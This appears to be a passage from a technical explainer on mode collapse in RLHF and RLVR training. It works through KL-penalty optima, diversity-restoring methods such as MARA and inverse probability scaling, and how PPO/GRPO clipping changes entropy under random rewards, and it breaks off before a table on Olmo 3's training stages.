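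GX-Chen and colleagues count a 97–3 split as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. That's a reasonable goal, especially for a developer who wants the model to discover new solutions. But by that standard, the reference model's correct answers had collapsed before reinforcement learning began. The imbalance came from pretraining or SFT, so it is not new damage from RLHF.

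Exact ties in reward are rare in RLHF, and even small gaps narrow the range of answers, as with the poems. If raters slightly prefer familiar text, the narrowing will tend to favour answers that were already common.

### Would a different KL penalty help?

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers. The forward KL averages log π_ref(y) − log π(y) over the reference model's answers, so it is large when the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives. People commonly call the reverse KL "mode seeking" and the forward KL "mass covering", which makes switching to the forward KL seem like an obvious way to preserve variety.

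GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this intuition comes from fitting models that are too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps. With the reverse KL, the curve settles on one hump, and with the forward KL, it spreads over both. A flexible model can match both humps with either KL, so the choice matters less.

Changing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the best model is

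π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have the same reward, the denominators are equal and the reference model's odds again stay the same. A rare correct answer gains nothing on a common one.

When rewards are unequal, the forward KL penalty concentrates probability less than the reverse KL penalty does. In the poem example with β at 0.001, the forward penalty leaves poem 1 with a probability of about 2.5% and poem 3 with about 0.5%, while the reverse penalty leaves poem 1 with about three in a billion. But even with the forward penalty, poem 2 has a probability of 97% because its reward is 0.02 higher.

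### Two results in the penalty's favour

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse altogether. The paper describes training a reward model against a generator that learns to write convincing mistakes, where the generator must not keep making the same one. The proof is that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, the optimal policy π* does too, because it multiplies that probability by an exponential, which is always positive.

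The theorem correctly guarantees that no answer becomes impossible, but this is compatible with severe mode collapse. With β at 0.001, a user would have to request about 290 million poems to expect to see poem 1 once. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in their next remark that the best model concentrates on the top-scoring answers as the penalty shrinks.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the penalty in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a tiny one-layer Transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, giving it a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. To measure variety, they sampled 100 routes for each pair of start and end points and counted the different correct ones.

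Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the number of different routes fell until only one per pair was left. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on those problems, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity as long as the starting model is reasonably capable, but can hinder a weak one.

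This fits with GX-Chen and colleagues' result because Wang and colleagues compare training with and without a penalty, while GX-Chen and colleagues compare the solution to an ideal in which all good answers are common. In the route experiment, all valid routes earned the same reward, so the penalty tended to preserve the starting model's mix of routes. That mix was varied because Wang and colleagues had first trained the model on ten random walks per pair. If the starting model had taken one route 97% of the time, the penalty would have preserved that imbalance.

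For RLHF, the most useful comparison is with the reference model. Most of that model's variety survives if the reward gaps between responses are small compared with β, but most of it can disappear if the gaps are large, even with a penalty in place.

### Rewards of one and zero

Dymetman examines the case where an answer is either right or wrong. Without a penalty, a model that repeats a single correct solution gets the same reward as one that uses every correct solution.

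Dymetman shows that as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In the maths example, that is the 97–3 split between algebra and graphs. So when the rewards are binary and training includes even a weak KL penalty, the ideal solution keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers. If an RLVR model trained with a penalty has lost some of that variety, we need an explanation other than the objective.

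The one Dymetman offers is that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. His toy example uses sequences of three symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The trained model can only see the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so by the third position it no longer has access to the first. These were the results for different values of β:

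| β | What the trained model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

A model with so little memory can be right most reliably by repeating one symbol. This model ended up giving almost no probability to six valid sequences that together would have had about 49% under the filtered model.

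Dymetman notes that the same kind of model could have come much closer to the filtered model. When he fitted it to the filtered model with the forward KL, it kept more variety, but only about 39% of its sequences were valid. He presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. A large language model has access to all of its previous output, so we can't assume that its limitations have a comparable effect.

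His formulas also suggest that developers may be using a weaker penalty than they need. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time. The best model is then right 90% of the time when β is about 0.23, and 99.9% of the time when β is about 0.11. Even the smaller β is a hundred times the value GX-Chen and colleagues call common. These figures assume that training reaches the ideal solution, and a real run might need a smaller β to get the same accuracy.

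Dymetman also proposes using a forward KL, but unlike the penalty above, he would minimise it from the filtered model to the trained model, which makes the filtered model the target. He cites two empirical studies, one of which he co-wrote, in which moving away from the reverse KL improved diversity. This requires samples from the filtered model, or something close to it, which can be hard to get when correct answers are rare.

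### A feedback loop without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the expected return, E[r(y)], itself. This average multiplies each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which they argue makes the probabilities of common outcomes grow faster.

They analyse a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and improves in infinitely small steps. Let p be an outcome's probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. They prove that the log odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

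p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. A then pulls further ahead of B at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, although both earn the same reward. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages shrink toward zero.

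The abstract describes this less accurately, as a change in log odds proportional to the difference in reward. Under that rule, tied answers would never drift apart. The theorem shows that they can, but it also makes the paper's title doubtful. Expected return is the same for every mixture of A and B, so it does not favour A. The drift comes from the steps training takes to raise the average reward, so it depends more on the update rule than on the objective's best solution.

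Sinha and colleagues also write that collapse is inevitable as long as expected return remains the objective. This doesn't carry over directly to RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty changes the objective. The ratio formula gives finite odds between any two answers that the reference model can produce. Sinha and colleagues rightly warn that the penalty may be too weak to preserve useful variety, but the theorem doesn't show that it must fail.

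### Changing the objective and keeping the evaluator

If the objective causes narrowing, changing it should restore variety even when the raters, the reward model and the automatic check stay the same. Researchers have tried this in three ways.

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer first sets a threshold for a good answer. MARA leaves all scores below the threshold alone. Among the good answers, it picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z, and gives every good answer y the new reward

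r(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is in the reference model. With β at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95, poem 1 is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.00, while poem 2 gets 1.051 and poem 3 gets 1.092. With these rewards, the formula for π* gives each poem a probability of exactly a third.

In their simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2 in a set format. Both answers earned the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the model was more likely to write before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

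A second test used open-ended chat prompts, a learned reward model and Qwen3-1.7B. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that GX-Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, and the last column counts answers that differ in substance:

| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
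| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

This is weaker support, because ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers and had increased the variety of wording, so there was little lost variety to restore. The reverse-KL version of MARA had the least variety of meaning of all five models, and its lead in distinct answers was within the margin of error. The forward-KL version did better, with about 0.7 more distinct answers than RLOO.

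Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which they call inverse probability scaling. They estimate that probability by having the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and measuring the share that reach the outcome. Suppose 12 of 16 answers reach correct outcome A and 3 reach correct outcome B, and each correct answer starts with a reward of 1. After scaling, each A gets 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.1875, or about 5.33. Both outcomes then total 16, so A no longer receives more total reward for being more common. In theory, training can then settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

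They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which many hypotheses fit the same evidence, for example different 3D structures that look the same from above. Because each puzzle has a finite list of valid answers, they could measure what share of the list a model found:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
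| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and a biased human rater can't explain them, but their size depends on the settings. On the causal graphs, Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling. The results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table shows the best one.

The method would also be harder to apply to ordinary chat. If a model writes 16 poems that all differ by at least a word, each has a share of one sixteenth and the scaling changes nothing. Someone would first have to decide which poems count as the same. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, either. With rewards of 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98, the three poems would get almost equal shares. But subtracting 0.97 from every score would give poem 2 about 56% and poem 3 about 11%, even though the raters' predicted choices would all stay the same.

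A third method comes from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, who attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty itself. In one of their examples, a model writes three stories about a doctor and a relative, and all three open with "Dr. Amelia". The KL penalty combines two things, a reward for entropy and a reward for writing what the reference model would probably have written. Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights, α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference model, so the objective becomes

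E[r(y)] + α·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)]

where H is entropy. If α equals β, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. In general, the best model is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). With β at 0.01 and α at 0.1, the three poems get about 34%, 40% and 26%, compared with 18%, 81% and 1% when both weights are 0.01.

Raising α has the same effect on the ideal solution as raising the temperature of whole answers. Ordinary temperature applies to one token at a time, which is why janus's samples became incoherent. Temperature on whole answers can make a second good poem more likely without boosting thousands of nonsense tokens by as much.

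When α is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, weighted by the reference model. With an ordinary KL penalty and a small β, it exaggerates the majority opinion, as in the "Certainly!" example. This happens because the weight on entropy is small, and removing the penalty altogether would make the exaggeration worse.

Slocum and colleagues report more varied wording and meaning, a wider range of social viewpoints, and higher accuracy on hard problems where the model gets many attempts. They found that values between the ordinary setting and α = 1 worked best, perhaps partly because the ratings were noisy. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the study's dataset. If much of that was careless clicking, a model that reproduced the split would also reproduce the mistakes, while favouring the majority would cancel out individual errors. But favouring the majority would also erase any real differences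 in taste.

### What a successful fix proves

When the automatic check is right and changing the objective restores variety, the scores alone can't have caused the original loss of variety. The HypoSpace puzzles and the choice between 1 and 2 are good evidence of this. They also show that developers can sometimes keep more variety without finding better raters.

It is harder to conclude that the objective caused the loss, because an entropy bonus counteracts narrowing whatever its cause. In the experiment with 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the best model should have kept the starting model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, runs that produced only one number narrowed further than the objective required. MARA's theory therefore only partly explains the collapse that MARA prevented. The rest probably came from the way training repeats whatever it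 happens to sample.

A learned reward model also makes gains in variety harder to explain. MARA ignores score differences among answers above the threshold. Some of those differences reflect real quality and others are evaluator mistakes, so variety could increase because MARA corrects the objective or because it ignores bad scores. Slocum and colleagues' method keeps the scores but gives them less influence, which also reduces the effect of any errors in them.

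The ratio formula allows a more direct test. A researcher who has the reference model, the reward model and β can calculate the expected odds between two answers and compare them with the trained model's odds. The objective and the scores explain the result if the odds match, but if the trained model's odds are more lopsided than predicted, the excess came from the training process. In Kirk and colleagues' sweep, a larger β reduced variety, which suggests that real runs can be far from the prediction.

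## Does training narrow a model even when the reward says nothing?

If a trained model has less variety than the objective's best solution, the training process must have removed the rest. Researchers can study that process by making the reward uninformative, either giving every answer the same reward or setting each reward by coin toss. The model then can't exploit the evaluator, because nothing about an answer affects its score. The objective doesn't favour a narrow model either, because every model earns the same average reward. Any narrowing must therefore come from sampling answers and updating the model on them.

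### One step with a constant reward

REINFORCE is the simplest of the algorithms in this family. It samples an answer and makes that answer more probable, in proportion to the reward. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. After sampling a token, REINFORCE changes each token's logit by

step size × reward × (s − p)

where p is the token's current probability, and s is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others.

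Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The reward is always 1, and so is the step size:

| Sampled token | Chance | Change in the favourite's logit | Change in the other logit | Favourite's new probability | New entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 85.6% | 0.411 |
| Other | 20% | −0.8 | +0.8 | 44.7% | 0.687 |

The average change in each logit is zero, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, but the expected entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.467 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Entropy falls because the step moves the model at random, and four times in five the move makes the 80–20 split more lopsided. The update isn't biased toward the favourite, whose average probability falls slightly, to 77%.

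A single step doesn't always lower expected entropy. From a 95–5 split, the same calculation gives a small rise, from 0.199 to 0.204 nats, because the rare draw of the less likely token flattens the distribution so much. But a lopsided split tends to persist, because the model seldom samples the less likely token, and sampling the more likely one changes very little. Over many steps, a model can therefore spend long stretches close to certainty, even though the reward favours neither token.

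Developers normally subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, from each reward before the update. If every reward is 1, the baseline is also 1, the difference is zero, and the model doesn't change. GRPO's baseline is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. PPO learns its baseline, which would soon settle at 1. The effect in the table therefore mostly disappears in modern training if the reward is constant. Coin-flip rewards still change the model, because some answers in a group score above the average and others below it.

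### Constant rewards in machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) called this kind of narrowing the peakiness effect. The term means that the tokens that are already most likely tend to gain probability during training, whatever the reward.

They first ran a simulation that applied one REINFORCE step, with a constant reward of 1, to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The combined probability of the ten most likely tokens rose far more often than it fell.

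A second simulation used an informative reward with no errors in it. Of the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, the best had a reward of 2 and the other nine had a reward of 1. All other tokens had a reward of 0. Within 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001. Unless the best token had started as the second most likely, the model became almost certain of a token with a lower reward, because it sampled the best token too rarely to learn how good it was. An exploited evaluator can't explain this result, and neither can the objective, which is maximized by choosing the best token every time.

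Choshen and colleagues then trained a full system to translate German into English, using BLEU as the reward. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The system scored 30.31 before reinforcement learning and 30.73 after. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1, the system scored 30.72.

In the run with the real reward, the average entropy of the next token fell from 3.45 to 2.82 over a sample of 1,000 contexts. This doesn't show that a constant reward narrows a full translation system as much. When the researchers subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero, the system stopped learning, which is a further hint that the reward's content mattered little. The result was surprising because centring rewards on zero normally speeds up REINFORCE.

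Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in more settings. They used one model that had already trained on the same kind of text as the reinforcement learning used, and another that had trained on a different kind. Peakiness here is the relative rise in the probability of the most likely token:

| Training | Peakiness, familiar text | BLEU, familiar text | Peakiness, new text | BLEU, new text |
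|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| Real reward | 25% | 34.24 | 89% | 22.62 |
| Real reward with a baseline | 28% | 34.40 | 95% | 24.53 |
| Constant reward | 1% | 34.13 | 115% | 20.35 |

On new text, the constant reward more than doubled the top token's probability without improving the translations. With a lower learning rate, the average gain was only 0.09 BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that rewards do matter, and that Choshen and colleagues saw similar gains from both rewards because their model had little left to learn from familiar text.

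This is a good reply on translation quality, but the two papers' results on narrowing largely agree, since on new text the constant reward sharpened the model even more than the real reward did. On familiar text the constant reward hardly sharpened the model, so the effect can be large or negligible depending on the model and the data. The table also shows that a baseline doesn't prevent narrowing when the rewards are real, since peakiness was slightly higher with a baseline than without one.

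### Coin flips in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used RLVR on maths problems but gave out the rewards at random. Chen, Li and colleagues report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math models became much more accurate on the MATH500 benchmark, while several other model families showed no similar gains. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which they thought boosted answers that the model was already likely to give.

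Wu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the test was contaminated. They found evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen MATH500 problems. If so, random rewards might only have made memorised solutions more likely. Other researchers found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse, though they used a different dataset, shorter answers and a lower learning rate.

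Chen and colleagues argue that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 also improved with random rewards, while a small Qwen2.5-Math model, which might be contaminated too, did not improve as much. They suggest that strong models benefit because most of their sampled answers are already right, so random rewards do less harm. But they also report that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH500, which makes it a poor counterexample.

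This dispute is mainly about accuracy. Researchers can measure how a model's entropy changes when they train it on a reward that carries no information, whether or not the model has memorised the test.

### Why clipping changes entropy

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out how an update to a single token affects entropy. The result depends on whether the token belonged to a rewarded or a penalised answer, and on how likely it was:

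| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Penalised | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

With coin-flip rewards, a token is as likely to be in a rewarded answer as in a penalised one, so the effects of reward and penalty would approximately cancel if there were no clipping.

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates with the same batch of answers. For each token, they divide its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If this ratio rises above 1 + ε_high for a rewarded token, upper clipping stops the reward from pushing it higher. If the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low for a penalised token, lower clipping stops the penalty from pushing it lower. Both ε values are commonly 0.2.

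Clipping mostly affects rare tokens, as Hao and colleagues confirmed by counting clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run. A token that starts with a probability above about 83% can never reach a new-to-old probability ratio of 1.2, because its new probability would have to exceed 100%.

Here is an invented example. A rare token starts at 1%. Without clipping, a reward multiplies its probability by 1.5 and a penalty divides it by 1.5. For simplicity, treat the clipping limits as hard caps on each change:

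| Clipping | Probability after one reward and one penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Upper only | 0.8% |
| Lower only | 1.2% |
| Both | 0.96% |

Upper clipping blocks some increases in the probability of rare tokens, and lower clipping blocks some decreases. With both in place, a rare token still loses a little probability, because a 20% increase doesn't fully reverse a 20% cut. This may help explain why upper clipping has the stronger effect in practice.

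Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version. For small steps and random rewards that are symmetric around zero, one of their formulas makes the change in entropy proportional to

P_low · (S_low − H) − P_high · (S_high − H)

P_low is the probability that the model's next token has a ratio below the lower limit. S_low is the average surprise of such tokens, where a token's surprise is −log p. P_high and S_high are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit. H is the entropy, the average surprise over all tokens. If the tokens outside the limits are more surprising than average, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

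This condition doesn't hold for every distribution, so the proof also assumes that one token has nearly all the probability. Park and colleagues checked how often this happens in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

The theorem applies only to more extreme distributions than that. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the top token must have a probability of roughly 98.7% or more. At 99%, the nearest threshold the researchers measured, 63% of positions qualified before training and 86% after 360 steps. So at the start of training, the theorem doesn't cover about a third of positions, including those where several words are plausible. Evidence about these positions has to come from experiments.

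### Entropy under random rewards

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each problem and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Entropy fell during training when the upper and lower clipping limits (ε) were both 0.2, but rose when the researchers removed upper clipping and kept lower clipping. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. They averaged each entropy curve over three runs.

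Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo 2 models under symmetric clipping, so the cause is probably not peculiar to Qwen. It fell whether the chance of a reward of 1 was 30% or 70%, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not change the direction of either clipping effect.

The most informative control used a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random weights, which gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Park and colleagues had to tighten the clipping limits from 0.2 to 0.02 because clipping almost never occurred at 0.2. The model's entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data. Clipping apparently narrows a model only if pretraining has already concentrated its probability on a few tokens.

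Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a set of competition problems called DeepScaleR. They sampled 16 answers per problem, assigned each reward by a fair coin flip, set the clipping limit to 0.2 and left out the KL penalty. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their theorem on clipping covers only the upper limit, so only Park and colleagues prove that lower clipping raises entropy.

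The entropy changed even though clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in these runs. Random rewards have no consistent direction, so even a slight bias from clipping can accumulate over hundreds of updates.

Chen and colleagues also explain why entropy can rise without clipping. For two possible answers and small steps, they calculate that random rewards lower expected entropy when the more likely answer has a probability below about 82% and raise it when the probability is higher. The same threshold applies to small steps in the two-token example with a constant reward, which is why the 95–5 and 80–20 splits behaved differently. Since language models usually give one token nearly all the probability, unclipped updates will often increase their entropy.

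Clipping did not produce the gains in accuracy, though, so it can reduce a model's variety without making it better at maths. Contrary to the explanation in *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Chen and colleagues also estimate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

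Developers can't simply remove clipping, because it keeps training stable. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and accuracy collapsed.

### What changes when the reward is real

With correct rewards, clipping still moves entropy in the same directions. Park and colleagues showed this most directly by copying a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimizer state, then giving each copy the same next batch. The copies differed only in which kinds of clipping were on during the update. Lower clipping raised entropy by about 0.0005 or 0.0006, depending on whether upper clipping was also on. Upper clipping lowered it by about 0.0015, whether or not lower clipping was on. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update, and a training run has a great many updates.

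Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, report results on lower clipping that agree with those of Park and colleagues. When they raised ε_low from 0.2 to 0.28, the limit 1 − ε_low dropped from 0.8 to 0.72, lower clipping became weaker and entropy fell further. When they reduced ε_low to 0.12, entropy stayed higher. They write that a lower value of the lower threshold makes entropy collapse worse, which can seem to say the opposite, but by threshold they mean the limit 1 − ε_low, not ε_low.

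Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and found that raising ε_high to 0.28 made entropy increase instead of collapse. They also found that making more updates with each batch amplified the change in entropy in either direction. This would make sense if clipping is involved, because at the first update on a batch every ratio is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped.

But clipping isn't the only cause of narrowing in RLVR. When Park and colleagues switched off upper clipping and kept lower clipping, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under correct ones. They attribute the difference to training suppressing wrong solutions. Developers want some of that fall, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives less varied ones.

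A formula by Cui and colleagues (2025), from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describes how informative rewards affect entropy. As Chen and colleagues present it, one update changes entropy by approximately

−Cov(log π(y), A(y))

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, and A(y) is its advantage. The covariance is positive if likely answers tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Suppose a model gives answer P 70% of the time, Q 20% and R 10%, and only one of them is right:

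| Correct answer | Covariance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.31 | Falls |
| Q | −0.16 | Rises |
| R | −0.15 | Rises |

Training a model on problems it usually solves therefore narrows it, while training it on problems it usually gets wrong widens it at first. The covariance predicts whether entropy will fall even though every reward in the table is correct.

The covariance formula predicts zero entropy change for coin-flip rewards, because the rewards have no relation to the answers' probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that it leaves out clipping and the smaller effects of random steps, which are the only effects remaining in that case. The formula also predicts individual updates poorly. In tests on three Qwen models, Hao and colleagues found that its estimates had correlations of about 0 to 0.05 with measured entropy changes, compared with about 0.4 for their own token-by-token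 estimates. The formula is more useful for understanding the direction of a change than for predicting its size.

Hao and colleagues also ran GRPO using only correct answers or only wrong ones. Entropy collapsed quickly with only correct answers and stayed high with only wrong ones. The correct-only run resembles REINFORCE with a constant reward and no baseline, where every sampled answer counts as a success. In both cases, training keeps reinforcing answers the model already produces and never directly lowers the probability of any answer.

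Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023). The usual update compares each answer's reward with the average. Suppose a model writes two stories equally often, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the better story has an advantage of 0.05. Once the model writes that story 90% of the time, the average is 0.99 and the advantage is 0.01, which is still positive. Training therefore keeps making the story more likely, and a small difference in reward can eventually lead the model to write it almost every time.

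Turner instead proposes comparing each reward with a running estimate of that same answer's reward. The updates stop once the estimate is accurate, so a fixed reward can change the model only by a fixed amount. In the simplest case, where the estimate starts at zero and each update changes only the sampled answer's logit, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward. This has the same form as the best solution under a KL penalty.

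That similarity also limits the argument. Without a KL penalty, the usual update only moves the model toward the objective's optimum. Turner's argument explains how training gets there, but it doesn't show that the update rule narrows a model more than the objective requires. Clipping under random rewards is better evidence of that, because every model then scores equally well on the objective.

### Is the lost variety useful?

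Park and colleagues tested whether changing the clipping limits preserves anything of value. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards and tested it on four sets of competition problems, letting it attempt each problem 32 times. The share of problems that it solved at least once depends on variety, since 32 copies of one wrong solution are no better than one:

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
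|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower clipping | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper clipping | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Without upper clipping, the share of problems the model solved at least once was about five percentage points higher, while average accuracy was practically the same. This share rose from 26.3% to 38.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems, but fell slightly on MATH500, where results varied widely between runs. Each setting had only three runs. Still, the same automatic check scored the answers in every setting, so the update rule caused the model to miss at least some of these solutions.

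### From coin flips to a learned reward model

The translation and maths experiments used BLEU, an automatic check, a constant or a coin flip as the reward, and none used a reward model trained on human choices. How far their results apply to RLHF depends on what caused them.

Narrowing from a constant reward without a baseline is the least relevant to RLHF, where ties are rare and PPO normally uses a baseline. The experiments by Choshen and colleagues are useful mainly for showing that better scores after training don't prove the model learned from the reward.

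The results on clipping are more relevant, because PPO applies the same clipping rule whether the reward is random, comes from an automatic check of the answer, or comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. Clipping depends on the sign of an answer's advantage and on how far a token's probability has moved, so it can take effect even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. That makes it a plausible cause of some of the narrowing that Kirk and colleagues found with PPO. It can't explain any narrowing from best-of-N sampling, which doesn't update the model, or from standard DPO, which has no such clipping rule.

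The size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. Park and colleagues made 16 updates with each batch of answers, which let the ratios drift far. An RLHF run that makes only one or two updates per batch would clip much less. Their finding that one token usually dominates comes from maths and science questions. A model writing a poem or recommending a restaurant may have more words to choose from, so clipping might have a different effect.

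If the reward is uninformative, the reference model is the best solution under a KL penalty, so the penalty pulls the model back toward its original variety. Park and colleagues still saw the effects of clipping with a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001, though a stronger penalty might outweigh them.

Entropy curves need to be paired with direct comparisons of several answers to the same prompt, because lower token entropy does not prove that a chat model's answers have become less varied in substance.

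A more direct experiment would train a chat model with a real reward model but shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt. The rewards would keep the same average and spread, but an answer's score would no longer depend on its content. Comparing this run with an ordinary one that uses the same β, clipping limits and number of updates would show how much variety the update rule removes on its own. Repeating both runs without upper clipping would show how much of the loss is due to that clipping.

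Even then, researchers couldn't subtract one loss of variety from the other. A real reward concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, which changes how often clipping occurs and which tokens it affects. If the reward model slightly overrates an already common stock phrase, upper clipping can limit increases in the probability of rarer alternatives while the phrase's probability keeps rising. The reward model's bias and the update rule would both contribute to the same loss of variety.

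## How much of the narrowing comes from the training data?

The experiments with random rewards changed the reward or the clipping limits but not the data, so they can't show how much the data contribute. The SFT stage before RLHF is a good place to look for the data's effect, because it has no scores for the model to exploit.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured output variety after each training stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the training recipe for each branch.

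### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compare three lineages, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model.

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. It was trained first with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then with RLVR with no KL penalty.

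Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples contained no reasoning text. They also included calls to outside software and came from more sources, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, and a GPT model had picked the better answer in some of them.

RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in the kind of task rewarded and the length of training.

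Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They usually took 500 prompts per task and sampled 16 answers to each. They removed any reasoning text before measuring variety. Like Kirk and colleagues, they measured variety in wording, meaning and logic separately. They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. For 16 answers, it runs from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated).

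This table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

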